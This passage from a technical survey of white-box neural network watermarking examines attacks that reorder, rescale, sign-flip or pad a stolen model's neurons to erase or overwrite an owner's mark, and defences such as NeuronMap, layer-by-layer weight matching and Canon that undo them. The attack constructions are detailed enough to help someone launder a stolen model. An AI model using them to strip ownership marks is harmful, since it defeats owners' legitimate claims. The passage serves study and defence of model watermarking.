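6. Choose the row with the smallest $d$, swap it into the first place in $Y$, and multiply it by its $\beta$. Record the swap and the factor in $\hat\phi$.
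7. Repeat with the next row of $Y^\phi$ until every row has a match.

These are the differences $d$ for the example network with the original two probes:

| Attacked row | Against (3, 1) | Against (2, 0) | Against (0, 3) | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 12) | 129.6 | 144 | 0 | third neuron, β = 4 |
| (1.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.25 | already matched | first neuron, β = 0.5 |
| (4, 0) | already matched | 0 | already matched | second neuron, β = 2 |

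The result is the attacker's $\phi$. Dividing the hidden weights by 4, 0.5 and 2 and moving them back restores the message 110.

A layer of 512 neurons has about 2<sup>3,875</sup> possible orders, but the algorithm compares pairs of rows instead of trying whole orders, so it needs only 131,328 comparisons. The scaling doesn't affect the matching, because for a given $a$, the smallest $d$ belongs to the row whose direction is closest to that of $a$, regardless of that row's length.

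Li and colleagues write that their algorithm's output always has positive factors, but no step in the printed version rejects a negative $\beta$. Responses taken after normalisation, unlike those taken straight from ReLU, can produce a negative $\beta$. In that case the missing check is useful, because the algorithm would detect the reversal of $\gamma$ and $\beta$ that they overlook in their completeness theorem.

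Neurons that output zero for every probe cause more trouble. A row of zeros fits every original row perfectly with $\beta = 0$, so it can be matched to a working neuron's position. An implementation would have to set these neurons aside before matching.

For convolutional layers, Li and colleagues use the value of one fixed pixel as each filter's response. If the watermark is in the weights, the judge must also run the matching on the previous layer, which doubles the time.

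NeuronMap would also miss one kind of rescaling that affects weight marks in normalised networks. It compares the outputs of the whole layer, including normalisation, and the extra scaling factor that normalisation allows doesn't change those outputs. The matching would therefore restore the neuron order but not detect the factor. Li and colleagues' tests could not reveal this because their attack always used the same factor on the weights and on $\gamma$. An owner could probably fix the problem by recording responses before normalisation.

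### Why random probes won

Li and colleagues compared three kinds of probe: training samples, random inputs, and inputs optimised to tell the neurons apart. To make the optimised probes, they sorted the layer's ordinary responses into a few levels and gave each neuron its own sequence of levels, one per probe. They then adjusted each input until the neurons responded at roughly the assigned levels. Ten probes and two levels give 1,024 sequences, enough for a layer of 512 neurons.

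When the thief had only reordered and rescaled the neurons, random inputs, training samples and optimised probes all recovered the original order perfectly, even with ten probes. After fine-tuning, the optimised probes consistently did worse than the other two. They drive neurons to extreme responses, which shifted more when the weights changed. Generating them also took longer than the matching in most cases. Training samples are as quick to prepare as random inputs, but the owner would have to show them to the judge, and they may be private. Li and colleagues recommend using many random probes, since more probes generally gave a better match.

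In 2021 Li, Wang and Zhu put 98.4% of the neurons in one layer back in place using optimised probes, but only 2.3% using random noise and 1.0% using training images. Noise and training images probably did badly because the method rounded each response to one of two levels, about 0 and 2.5, and identified a neuron by 160 of these rounded values. Rounding discards most of the information in an ordinary response, which usually lies between the two levels. NeuronMap keeps the exact values, so it doesn't need inputs that force neurons to one level or the other.

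De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues (2023) also had trouble with optimised probes. In *Find the Lady*, they optimised a single input to spread out one layer's responses as far as possible. After training the model for 1% longer, they could correctly identify only 10% of the neurons with this input. Using a separate input for each neuron was much more robust, but the stored inputs took up more space than the model.

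### Fine-tuning before the attack

NeuronMap restored the AUC to 1.00 against the plain attack for all five verifiers on all six networks. Li and colleagues also ran the unrelated models through the matching, so these scores account for any new false matches.

A thief with some data could fine-tune the model before transforming it, or fine-prune it (remove some weights and then train the rest). Li and colleagues tried both, with twenty passes of training and 100 random probes. The table gives the lowest and highest AUC across the six networks and five verifiers.

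| What the thief did | Ordinary verifier | With NeuronMap |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.98–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Fine-pruning | 0.93–1.00 | 0.94–1.00 |
| Fine-tuning, then the attack | 0.00–0.57 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Fine-pruning, then the attack | 0.00–0.55 | 0.94–1.00 |

With NeuronMap, the scores are about the same whether or not the thief also transformed the model, so the remaining losses come almost entirely from the pruning and training. In ResNet-101, for example, fine-pruning alone raised the bit error rate of Uchida's mark by 8.4 percentage points. When the thief also transformed the model, the increase was 9.7 points after NeuronMap matched the neurons. Fine-pruning also lowered that network's accuracy by 3.28 points.

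In these tests, the thief always trained the model before transforming it. Li and colleagues argue that transforming first would be unattractive, because scaling changes the weights so much that the usual training settings no longer suit them. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), however, point out in *Independence Tests for Language Models* that reordering neurons before training is equivalent to reordering them afterwards, because standard training methods treat all the neurons in a layer alike. They note an exception for dropout, which switches off random neurons during training.

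### Matching weights from the input upwards

De Sousa Trias and colleagues' defence uses no probes, and it shows that Li and colleagues were too pessimistic about weights. A thief can't reorder the model's inputs, so in the first layer only the rows have moved. The judge compares these rows with the original ones by cosine similarity, which depends only on direction. The judge then puts the rows back in order and rearranges the next layer's columns to match, which leaves only that layer's rows out of order. The judge can repeat this layer by layer.

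The probe-input method was tested on nine image and video networks by shuffling the second-to-last layer and then altering the model. After further training for up to 10% of the original number of passes, the method recovered the position of every neuron in every network. Recovery was harder after pruning. With the smallest 91% of the layer's weights removed, the method still recovered every neuron in VGG-16, an image classifier, and 98.87% in ResNet-50, but only 65.88% in YOLO, an object detector. A companion paper, *A hitchhiker's guide to white-box neural network watermarking robustness*, applies the same idea to three watermarking methods.

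Comparing weights can distinguish neurons whose responses are too similar to tell apart. De Sousa Trias and colleagues found two neurons in VGG-16 whose responses to an image had a cosine similarity of 1, although the similarity of their weights was −0.02. Confusing two such neurons would do little harm to a watermark embedded in the responses, but it could corrupt one embedded in the weights.

The drawback is that the judge needs the owner's whole model, whereas NeuronMap needs records from only one or two layers. Scaling also needs separate treatment, and De Sousa Trias and colleagues suggest comparing the lengths of matched rows to detect and correct it. The judge would have to correct it before moving to the next layer, because uneven scaling of a layer's columns changes the direction of its rows.

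In the newest work, *MeMark*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) watermark spiking networks, whose neurons accumulate input until they cross a threshold and then emit a pulse. Each watermark bit depends on whether one chosen neuron is above or below its threshold at one chosen moment, so the verifier has to find exactly the right neurons. Shuffling 128 channels (groups of matching neurons) raised the bit error rate from 0 to 0.438. Riaño and colleagues then matched the channels by their responses to inputs unrelated to the secret key, which took about 13 seconds and brought the error rate back to 0.

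The same test on SpikeGPT, a language model with 215 million parameters, used 20 separately watermarked copies. Each watermark had 64 bits, and the verifier required 51 to match. After shuffling, the copies matched 32.6 bits on average, and all failed verification. After realignment, they matched 59.4 on average, the same as before the attack, and all passed.

### Could alignment incriminate an unrelated model?

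A verifier that can rearrange a model before reading its watermark will accept more models, possibly including unrelated ones. Li and colleagues measure this risk with the LFEA-distance, named after the attack's initials. This is the smallest difference between two weight matrices that can be reached by reordering their rows and columns and scaling them by positive factors. If the distance is small for two unrelated models, alignment could make one look like the other.

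They prove an upper bound on the distance, which suggests that it can become small when both matrices are mostly zeros. In the extreme case, where each matrix has a single positive entry in every row and column, the distance is zero. They then pruned one layer of their autoencoder step by step. After removing more than about 60% of the weights, they could no longer distinguish related from unrelated models by the distance between the models' aligned weights.

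Li and colleagues consider this risk insignificant because pruning 60% of every layer lowered accuracy by 55.0 points for LeNet and 86.7 points for ResNet-34. But a thief doesn't have to prune every layer, or to prune as crudely. When De Sousa Trias and colleagues removed the smallest 91% of the weights in a single layer of VGG-16, its test error rose only from 9.96% to 10.87%. A thief could therefore make the marked layer very sparse without losing much accuracy.

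Aligning an unrelated model with the marked one shouldn't make it appear to carry the watermark. A watermark carries more information than a distance between weights, and the matching doesn't use the secret key, so it has no tendency to favour the owner's message. Riaño and colleagues aligned an unrelated model with their marked one and measured a bit error rate (BER) of 0.531, no better than chance. When they shuffled the neurons of a marked copy and pruned 90% of its weights, the BER after realignment was at most 0.031.

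Zhu and colleagues test whether two models are related without using a watermark. Many language models contain layers in which two weight matrices feed the same hidden neurons. The test matches the neurons of the two models twice, once using each matrix, and checks whether the two matchings agree. They agree when the models are related, but only by chance when the models are unrelated, because each matching is then essentially arbitrary. The test returns a number between 0 and 1 that is close to 0 for related models.

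Across 141 pairs of independently trained models, the p-values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as expected for unrelated models. Zhu and colleagues also trained two models on the same data with the same method, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. At four points in training, the test gave p-values of 0.809, 0.443, 0.343 and 0.027. The last would count as a match under the common 5% threshold, so an accusation of theft should require a much stricter one. The test would still identify the related pairs, whose p-values were below 10<sup>−300</sup>.

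### Evidence that the owner could forge

NeuronMap adds the probes and reference responses to the owner's evidence. For 100 probes and a layer of 512 neurons, the responses are 51,200 numbers, or about 200 kilobytes. The owner has to send them to the judge over a secure channel, along with the key and the verifier. Li and colleagues treat this as a small addition, since white-box schemes usually assume such a channel.

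But the judge also has to know when the owner recorded the responses. A dishonest accuser could run the probes through someone else's model, shuffle the rows of the results, and present them as records from their own model. The judge's algorithm would then match the rows perfectly and rearrange the other person's model into whatever order the accuser chose. A layer of 512 neurons has about 2<sup>3,875</sup> orders, while there are only 2<sup>256</sup> possible 256-bit messages, so some order very probably produces the accuser's message. Finding that order could be difficult, but the accuser would have plenty of time to search.

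The owner should therefore register the probes and reference responses in advance, together with the key and the verifier. They could follow Riaño and colleagues' scheme, in which the owner publishes a timestamped code computed from the secret key and the exact model file before releasing the model. Changing either one afterwards would invalidate the code. The judge can also use the code to check that the owner's copy, which serves as the reference for any later alignment, is the registered one.

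Riaño and colleagues tested what happens without such a commitment. On an unmarked model, a key chosen at random matched 13 of 32 bits, but a claimant who inspected the model before choosing which neurons to read and which bits to expect matched all 32.

### A thief who interferes with the matching

Li and colleagues also consider a thief who has learned the probes and could use a non-linear attack to suppress the model's responses to them without changing its normal behaviour. They regard the threat as limited because the thief would have to change the model's architecture and could block only the probes that had leaked.

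The second limit may matter less if the probes are ordinary public images. A thief who knows that NeuronMap favours random probes could try to suppress responses to noise, which looks nothing like a photograph. Responses to ordinary images would be harder to block without harming the model. Such images can also carry enough information. Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Deep Learning Model Copyrights with Adversarial Example-Free Reuse Detection*, used 1,000 normal samples to compare four image classifiers with modified copies and with independently trained models. The copies' final-layer responses were closer to the originals' than the independent models' responses were.

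A thief could also add neurons. Jiang and colleagues describe attacks that split a real neuron into several proportional copies. This challenges Li and colleagues' expectation that added neurons would be easy to ignore because they couldn't behave like the originals.

Riaño and colleagues tried another attack, in which the thief fine-tunes the model to make its channels respond more alike. They still matched 98.4% of the channels correctly and read the watermark without errors. Plain fine-tuning did more damage, reducing correct matches to 82.8% and raising the BER to 0.031. But it also changed the model's performance much more, so the deliberate attack may have been too weak. A thief willing to train longer or give up some accuracy might disrupt the matching more.

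## Shuffling, scaling and sign flips against nine watermarking schemes

Li and colleagues' attack multiplies neurons only by positive numbers. A year earlier, Yan and colleagues had combined positive scaling with reordering and sign flips, and tried all three on nine white-box schemes. The attack erased the messages from all nine. The same five researchers later presented the work at the KDD data-mining conference as *Cracking White-box DNN Watermarks via Invariant Neuron Transforms* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), with a new title and their names in a different order.

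### Order, size and sign

Yan and colleagues observe that the result a white-box verifier extracts depends on the position, absolute size and sign of each weight or response it reads, which they call "intrinsic locality". Most verifiers first average the weights over some dimensions, but never all of them, so the order, sizes and signs along the remaining dimensions still affect the result.

The earlier example for Uchida's verifier shows the effect of shuffling, scaling and sign flips. The weights (0.2, −0.1, 0.4) and the key row (1, 3, −0.5) give a sum of −0.3, so the bit is 0. Swapping the first two weights, multiplying the first by 4, or reversing the sign of the second changes the sum to 0.3 and the bit to 1.

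However, a thief can't apply these transforms to individual weights. Each transform acts on a whole neuron or on all the weights that receive its output, so the weights inside one 3×3 block keep their arrangement and change only by a common factor. This explains one of the odd results below.

### Reversing signs through a normalisation layer

The sign flip needs a layer that normalises before the activation function, which is the usual arrangement in image networks. Write $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for the stored mean and standard deviation. The activation function then receives

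$$\gamma\,\frac{w \cdot x + b - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

The attacker reverses the signs of four things together: the weights $w$, the bias $b$, the running mean $\mu$ and the scale $\gamma$. The standard deviation and the shift $\beta$ stay as they were. The numerator changes sign, and so does the factor in front of it:

$$(-\gamma)\,\frac{-w \cdot x - b + \mu}{\sigma} + \beta = \gamma\,\frac{w \cdot x + b - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

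For example, a neuron might have weights (2, −1), bias 1, mean 3, standard deviation 2, scale 4 and shift 0.5. For the input (3, 1), the numerator is 5 + 1 − 3 = 3, and the result is 4 × 3/2 + 0.5 = 6.5. The sign flip negates the weights, bias, mean and scale. The numerator is then −5 − 1 + 3 = −3, and the result is still −4 × (−3/2) + 0.5 = 6.5.

The sign changes cancel before the activation function, so the next layer needs no adjustment and the flip works with any activation function, including sigmoid and GELU, which don't allow scaling. The proof that ReLU allows only positive factors still holds, because no negative factor reaches the ReLU. In a residual network, shortcuts require matching permutations and factors in different places, but the attacker can still choose each neuron's sign independently. The flip also causes no new rounding, since it changes only the bit that stores each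 number's sign.

The same cancellation limits what the flip can erase. The flip changes the weights and the convolution's raw output, but the responses after normalisation stay the same, so it can't remove a watermark that the verifier reads from those responses.

Batch normalisation stores its mean, but other normalisation layers compute theirs afresh for every input. Group normalisation, for example, divides a layer's neurons into groups and computes one mean and one standard deviation for each group. Yan and colleagues show that the attacker only has to reverse the signs of $w$, $b$ and $\gamma$, because the computed mean then changes sign automatically.

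That argument holds only if the attacker flips the whole group, a condition that Yan and colleagues don't state explicitly. Suppose two neurons in a group have the values 3 and 1, with a mean of 2 and a variance of 1. Flipping both signs gives a mean of −2 and the same variance. Flipping only the first gives −3 and 1, with a mean of −1 and a variance of 4, and the outputs change.

The size of the groups determines how many signs the attacker can choose independently. Instance normalisation treats every neuron as its own group, so each can have its own sign. Layer normalisation treats the whole layer as one group, so the attacker must flip all of its neurons or none. Flipping them all would only invert a mark like Uchida's, which leaves the owner's evidence intact.

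### Sign flips in a recurrent network

Recurrent networks often have no such normalisation, but the sign flip that tanh allows in a GRU also works in an LSTM, which carries a memory $c$ as well as a state $h$ from one step to the next:

$$c_t = f_t * c_{t-1} + i_t * \tanh(U h_{t-1} + Q x_t), \qquad h_t = o_t * \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are gates. As in the GRU, the attacker flips the signs of the weights in $U$ and $Q$ that produce a state entry, any bias and starting value, and every weight that multiplies the entry. The new contribution to the memory changes sign, so the memory changes sign, and then the state does too. The weight that connects the entry to itself is in both sets, so it flips twice and is unchanged.

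Yan and colleagues list tanh among the functions that allow scaling as well. That is wrong, since $\tanh(2)$ is 0.96 but $2\tanh(1)$ is 1.52. The only factor other than 1 that works is −1.

### The combined procedure

The full attack goes through the model layer by layer. In each layer, it shuffles the neurons into a random order, then rescales each neuron by a random positive factor, and finally flips the signs of randomly chosen neurons. Each step takes a few matrix multiplications.

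The scaling factors in the experiments were powers of two from 1 to 65,536. This choice avoids the rounding and batch normalisation problems described earlier, though a model in 16-bit format would need a narrower range.

Some architectures require the attacker to track more changes. Inception-V3, an image network, sends the same input through several parallel branches and joins their outputs end to end. The attacker can transform each branch separately, but must then compensate in every branch of the next module.

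### Nine schemes, one signature

Four of the nine schemes have already come up. They are Uchida's, DeepSigns and two passport schemes: DeepIPR, which is the extended version of Fan and colleagues' design, and Passport-Aware, from Zhang and colleagues. The other five date from 2021 and 2022:

- RIGA reads weights as Uchida's scheme does, but replaces the secret matrix with a small trained network.
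- Greedy Residuals flattens a layer's weights into a list, averages neighbouring values, keeps the larger results in each row and takes the sign of their average. It uses no secret matrix.
- IPR-GAN protects image generators and reads the signs of the scales $\gamma$ in their normalisation layers.
- Lottery Verification protects sparse networks, in which most weights are zero. It hides a QR code in the pattern of zero and non-zero weights.
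- IPR-IC protects models that write captions for images. It shows the model a chosen image and reads the signs of the LSTM's state.

Yan and colleagues trained a watermarked model for each scheme using its developers' code and settings. They used the message "this is my signature" for every scheme, though Greedy Residuals first encrypts it into 256 bits. Every scheme had a bit error rate (BER) of 0 before the attack. The table shows the BER after each transform alone and after all three combined.

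| Scheme | What the verifier reads | Scaling | Shuffling | Sign flips | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida | Averaged weights | 46.88% | 54.38% | 66.25% | 50.63% |
| RIGA | Weights, through a trained network | 44.18% | 33.66% | 52.03% | 49.78% |
| IPR-GAN | Signs of γ | 0% | 46.88% | 50% | 52.46% |
| Greedy Residuals | Signs of averages of large weights | 2.73% | 47.66% | 51.95% | 52.34% |
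| Lottery Verification | Positions of non-zero weights | 0% | 48.39% | 0% | 48.39% |
| DeepSigns | Average responses | 47.50% | 51.88% | 59.38% | 50.63% |
| IPR-IC | Signs of the LSTM state | 0% | 48.13% | 50% | 51.25% |
| DeepIPR | Signs of γ computed from a passport | 48.28% | 50.43% | 50% | 52.15% |
| Passport-Aware | Signs computed from a passport by a small network | 22.05% | 50.54% | 44.77% | 51.73% |

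Task performance stayed the same to the last reported digit for all nine schemes. Uchida's network classified 91.55% of its test images correctly before and after, and the captioning model kept its score of 72.06 on BLEU-1, a measure of word overlap with human captions.

The message has 20 characters of eight bits each, or 160 bits. If each bit were guessed at random, the BER would have a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, so final values between 48.39% and 52.46% are what an unrelated model would give. Shuffling is the most effective single transform, bringing the BER within five points of 50% for eight of the nine schemes, all except RIGA.

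RIGA's developers knew that neurons can be reordered. To make the mark harder to spot, they sort the weights during training before passing them to a detector that distinguishes marked models from unmarked ones. But they don't sort the weights that go into the extractor, where the order matters for ownership. A BER of 33.66% after shuffling might still help an owner who knew what the trained extractor returns for unmarked models, but sign flips alone remove that possibility.

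Yan and colleagues also dispute Lukas and colleagues' statement that reordering can't harm Uchida's mark. Yan and colleagues' 54.38% result supports their objection for marks in deeper layers. The two groups' results are compatible if Lukas and colleagues tested the first layer, as seems likely.

### What the surviving marks ignore

The zeros in the table all have simple causes. IPR-GAN reads only the sign of each stored scale, which multiplying by a positive factor never changes. But flipping the signs of a random half of the scales corrupts half of the bits.

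Lottery Verification uses only the pattern of zero and non-zero weights, not their signs or sizes. Scaling and sign flips don't change which weights are zero, so only shuffling the neurons alters this pattern. Shuffling alone therefore gives exactly the same result as all three transforms together, 48.39%.

Yan and colleagues explain the zero for IPR-IC the same way as for IPR-GAN, because the verifier again checks only signs. The LSTM's state also can't be scaled without changing the model's outputs, since tanh doesn't preserve scaling. Even a verifier that measured the sizes of the state entries would therefore be safe from scaling, though not from shuffling or sign flips.

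Greedy Residuals got only 7 of 256 bits wrong after scaling. Flattening a layer probably keeps each filter's weights next to each other, so most rows of the flattened weights come from a single filter. Scaling multiplies the weights in such a row by the same positive number, which changes neither which of them are largest nor the sign of their average. Shuffling does remove the watermark, because it moves whole filters to other rows. The watermark is in the first layer, where Uchida's averaging over filters would have protected it.

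Whether 7 wrong bits matter depends on the verifier. Yan and colleagues point out that the message is encrypted, so even a few wrong bits prevent it from matching the owner's identity. A verifier that counted matching bits would find 249 of 256 correct, which is overwhelming evidence of the watermark.

DeepIPR also reads signs of $\gamma$, yet scaling raises its BER to 48.28%. IPR-GAN reads a stored $\gamma$, while DeepIPR computes it by running the passport through the layer's weights. Scaling the previous layer's neurons divides those weights by different amounts. Suppose three input channels contribute 3, −2 and 1 to one value of $\gamma$, for a total of 2. If the attacker scales the corresponding neurons by 4, 1 and 2, the contributions become 0.75, −2 and 0.5. They now sum to −0.75, so the bit flips even though all three multipliers are positive.

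### Why passport schemes fail twice

An owner with a passport can show the signature and show that the model still works with the secret layers in place. The attack destroys both pieces of evidence. With the private passport, DeepIPR's accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, fell from 67.89% to 0.30%. Passport-Aware's fell from 72.74% to 1%, the same as guessing. The shipped versions kept their accuracy of 67.94% and 74.78%, respectively.

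Each transform alone is enough to cause this. DeepIPR's accuracy with the passport was 1.13% after scaling, 1.77% after shuffling and 4.91% after sign flips, and Passport-Aware's was 1% after each.

The sign flip does its damage through the shift $\beta$. In the shipped model $\beta$ is a stored number, and the attacker leaves it alone. In DeepIPR's private layer, both $\gamma$ and $\beta$ come from the weights, so reversing the weights reverses both. The attack needs $\gamma$ to change sign, but $\beta$ should have stayed the same:

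$$(-\gamma)\,\frac{-w \cdot x - b + \mu}{\sigma} - \beta = \gamma\,\frac{w \cdot x + b - \mu}{\sigma} - \beta$$

If the first term is 2 and the shift is 0.5, the neuron should output 2.5 but outputs 1.5. Errors like this in every layer ruin the classification.

Shuffling and scaling cause errors in the next layer. When the attacker moves a neuron, its computed scale and shift move with it, so only the order of the layer's output changes. The next layer's weights are now arranged for that new order, but its passport still has its channels in the owner's order, so the scale and shift computed from it are wrong.

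Passport-Aware adds another fixed component, a small network that turns the passport's output into $\gamma$ and $\beta$. The owner trained this network on outputs in their original order and scale, so it doesn't fit the transformed model. The owner's private means and variances no longer fit the rescaled weights either. Yan and colleagues argue that the owner can't adapt these parts without knowing which random transforms the thief applied.

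Fan and colleagues designed the accuracy test to expose forgers, but after the attack the real owner's passport fails it too. A judge who applied the test as designed would take the owner for a forger, which is worse for the owner than a lost signature.

### Changing only some of the neurons

Transforming every neuron leaves the model's outputs unchanged, so a thief has little reason to transform only some of them. Partial attacks are still useful for measuring how many changed neurons a watermark can tolerate. Against Uchida's scheme, scaling and the combined attack each erased the watermark completely by changing fewer than 10% of the neurons. Shuffling and sign flips had to change more.

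The size of the scaling factors explains the difference. Half of them are 256 or more, so a few scaled neurons outweigh all the others in the verifier's sums, while a flipped or relocated neuron contributes only as much as it did before. Changing about 20% of the neurons was enough to make Lottery Verification's QR code unreadable, despite its built-in error correction.

Yan and colleagues report the most detail for Passport-Aware. These figures come from a separate run, so the last row differs slightly from the earlier table.

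| Share of neurons changed | BER | Accuracy with the passport | Accuracy as shipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 72.73% | 74.68% |
| 1/16 | 8.04% | 1.00% | 74.68% |
| 1/8 | 16.46% | 1.00% | 74.68% |
| 1/4 | 30.28% | 1.00% | 74.68% |
| 1/2 | 45.83% | 1.00% | 74.68% |
| All | 50.96% | 1.00% | 74.68% |

The accuracy test fails with far fewer neurons changed than the signature check does. Changing one neuron in sixteen is enough to make the model useless with the passport but leaves 92% of the signature bits correct.

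Yan and colleagues describe the signature as increasingly unreadable, especially once an eighth of the neurons have changed. The decoded text is mostly gibberish by then, but the signature remains usable as evidence for longer. Even at a bit error rate of 30.28%, about 48 of the 160 bits are wrong, five standard deviations below the 80 expected by chance. An owner who counted bits instead of reading the decoded text could still prove a match with a quarter of the neurons changed, but probably not with half.

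### Could an owner use a BER above 50%?

Seven of the nine final bit error rates are slightly above 50%, and Uchida's scheme reached 66.25% under sign flips alone. A verifier that accepts only low error rates would reject such a model, although an error rate far above 50% is as suspicious as one far below it.

The same issue arises for watermarks in AI-generated images. In *Evading Watermark based Detection of AI-Generated Content*, Jiang, Zhang and Gong (2023) propose a "double-tail" detector that flags an image when the share of matching bits is either unusually high or unusually low. It always catches an attack that flips every bit, which an ordinary detector always misses. They therefore built a second attack that steers the extracted message towards a random one. The attacker doesn't need to know the true message, because a random message matches about half of the bits of any message.

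A verifier using a two-tailed test could have caught a thief who used only sign flips on Uchida's mark. The BER was 66.25%, or 106 wrong bits out of 160. That is about four standard deviations above the 50% expected by chance, and an unrelated model would be that far from 50% in either direction less than once in 10,000 cases. The excess probably arose because more than half of the important neurons happened to flip, which pushed the verifier's sums towards the opposite of their old values. DeepSigns had a smaller excess, with a BER of 59.38%, which an unrelated model would reach much more often.

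This verifier has no advantage against the combined attack. Shuffling the input channels breaks the link between the old sums and the new ones, so an uneven draw of signs no longer pushes the bits in any particular direction. The small excesses in the last column are well within what chance would produce. The thief needs no access to the verifier to get the random message that Jiang, Zhang and Gong had to search for with an optimisation procedure.

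### A thief's own signature

A thief who chooses the transforms deliberately, rather than at random, can write a new message as well as erase the old one. If a scheme reads its message from the signs of stored scale factors, the thief can choose which neurons to flip so that the signs encode the thief's name. Yan and colleagues describe this as an overwriting attack that takes almost no effort. The model's outputs stay the same, the owner's signature is gone, and the new one matches perfectly. Earlier overwriting attacks had to retrain the model with the watermarking algorithm, which requires data and knowledge of the scheme.

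An owner who registered the model first could show that the thief's claim came later, but would still need another way to link the altered model to the registered one.

### The proposed defences

Yan and colleagues consider a defense that undoes the transforms before verification. They argue that a chain of different transforms is hard to reverse, and that a thief can make it harder by adding fine-tuning or pruning.

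A long chain of shuffles, scalings and sign flips is no more complicated than a single step, because each neuron still ends up with one new position, one scale factor and one sign. Li and colleagues' NeuronMap can recover the positions and scale factors. It compares normalised responses, which hide sign flips, so an owner with a weight-based watermark would also have to compare the raw outputs or the weights themselves. A flipped neuron is easy to recognise there because it matches its original except for a factor of −1.

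The owner needs a reference to put the neurons back in their places. Jiang and colleagues, in their 2026 defence of white-box marks, distinguish between a defender who has only the training data and one who also has the original model. The data help reveal that something is unusual, but the reference comes from the original model.

Another option is to sort the weights before computing the mark, in both training and verification, so that their original order no longer matters. Yan and colleagues call this plausible against shuffling. It does little against scaling and sign flips, which can change the sorted order. For example, sorting (0.2, −0.1, 0.4) in ascending order puts the second weight first. If the thief flips the sign of the first weight, the list becomes (−0.2, −0.1, 0.4), and sorting puts the first weight first.

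They also warn that a defence mustn't harm the model's performance or produce false accusations. Sorting the weights risks false accusations because any two sorted lists rise from negative to positive values. The sorted weights of unrelated models therefore resemble each other, and the bits read from them would no longer behave like independent coin tosses.

Several of the nine schemes pair their white-box mark with a black-box one, and Yan and colleagues write that such hybrids "could hardly survive" the attack. This overstates the result, because the attack removes only the white-box mark, which is the second and stronger stage of the owner's proof. A thief would have to remove the black-box mark by other means, which Yan and colleagues argue are improving.

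They mainly recommend building marks from quantities that none of the three transforms can change, but not all later designs have done so. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (Yao, Song and Jin, 2026) hashes a secret key to produce the owner's message, then uses the message to choose which weights carry it. The method repeats the message's bits along the flattened list of weights and keeps only the weights that line up with a 1. With the message 1010 and 16 weights, the first round keeps the 1st, 3rd, 5th and so on, and a second round on those weights keeps the 1st, 5th, 9th and 13th of the original list.

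This makes forgery much harder, because changing the key changes both the message and the weights it selects. The mark also survived an attempt to overwrite it with an embedding strength 1,000 times the original, while the same attack raised the bit error rate of Uchida's mark to 46.1%. But the threat model covers only forging, overwriting, fine-tuning and pruning. The filter selects weights by their position, so a thief who shuffled the neurons would put different weights in the selected places. The verifier requires at least 88.29% of 256 bits to match, and a shuffled copy would probably match about half.

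## Adding neurons that cancel out, and finding them again

Shuffling, scaling and sign flips leave every layer with the same number of neurons. In their 2023 paper, Yan and colleagues also changed that number by inserting dummy neurons, which a thief can add alone or in groups without changing the model's output for any input. They named the attack neural structural obfuscation and tried it on the same nine schemes as before. In 2026, Jiang and colleagues published Canon, a defence that finds and removes the added neurons.

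### Three constructions

The next layer multiplies each neuron's response by that neuron's outgoing weights and adds the results. Let $u_k$ be the incoming weights of the $k$-th added neuron, $g_k$ its response and $v_k$ its outgoing weights. The neuron then contributes $v_k g_k$ to the next layer.

The examples use the three-neuron network from earlier. Its hidden neurons have incoming weights (1, 2), (3, −1) and (−2, 1), and its output weights are (1, −2, 4). For the input (1, 1), the hidden neurons produce 3, 2 and 0, so the network's output is 3 − 4 + 0 = −1.

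NeuronZero gives an added neuron outgoing weights of zero, or else incoming weights and a bias of zero:

$$v_k = 0 \quad \text{or} \quad u_k = 0$$

Suppose a neuron with incoming weights (5, −3) and outgoing weight 0 is added. It responds to (1, 1) with 2 and contributes 0 × 2 = 0, so the output is still −1.

NeuronClique adds a group of $d$ neurons with identical incoming weights, and outgoing weights that sum to zero:

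$$u_1 = u_2 = \dots = u_d, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{d} v_k = 0$$

We can add two neurons that both have incoming weights (2, −1), with outgoing weights 3 and −3. For the input (1, 1), each neuron outputs 1, so together they contribute 3 − 3 = 0.

NeuronSplit replaces an existing neuron with several copies. Each copy has the original's incoming weights $w_{\text{in}}$, and their outgoing weights sum to the original's $w_{\text{out}}$:

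$$u_1 = \dots = u_{d+1} = w_{\text{in}}, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{d+1} v_k = w_{\text{out}}$$

Suppose we replace the first hidden neuron, whose output weight is 1, with two copies whose output weights are 5 and −4. Both copies output 3 for the input (1, 1), so together they contribute 5 × 3 − 4 × 3 = 3, as the original did.

NeuronClique and NeuronSplit work with any activation function, because they rely only on neurons with the same incoming weights and bias producing the same output. With NeuronZero, the thief has to set the added neurons' outgoing weights to zero in a sigmoid layer, because a sigmoid turns 0 into 0.5.

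### The same constructions as matrices

Jiang and colleagues write all of these changes in one form. Let $y$ be the original layer's responses and $\tilde y$ the widened layer's. For each construction there is a matrix $M$ that turns the new responses back into the old ones, and the next layer's weights $W'$ absorb it:

$$y = M\tilde y, \qquad W' \to W'M$$

The next layer then computes $W'M\tilde y = W'y$, exactly as before. For the three examples, with the added neurons at the end of the layer, the matrices are

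$$M_{\text{zero}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad M_{\text{clique}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&3&-3\\0&1&0&0&0\\0&0&1&0&0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad M_{\text{split}} = \begin{pmatrix} 5&0&0&-4\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the clique example, the wide layer outputs (3, 2, 0, 1, 1) for the input (1, 1), and multiplying this by $M_{\text{clique}}$ gives back (3, 2, 0). Multiplying the output weights (1, −2, 4) by the same matrix gives the new output weights (1, −2, 4, 3, −3).

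Li and colleagues' attack is the case where $M$ is square and equals $\phi^{-1}$. When the thief adds neurons, $M$ has more columns than rows, so it has no inverse. The cancelling pair in the example computes something the original layer never computed, so no matrix could produce the pair's responses from the original layer's responses.

### Hiding the additions

A judge can spot a neuron with all-zero weights by looking. For the other two constructions, Yan and colleagues draw the new weights from the same distribution as the real ones, and set one member of each group to whatever value gives the required sum. To hide the copies, they then shuffle the neurons and scale them by positive factors, so that the copies are neither next to each other nor the same size.

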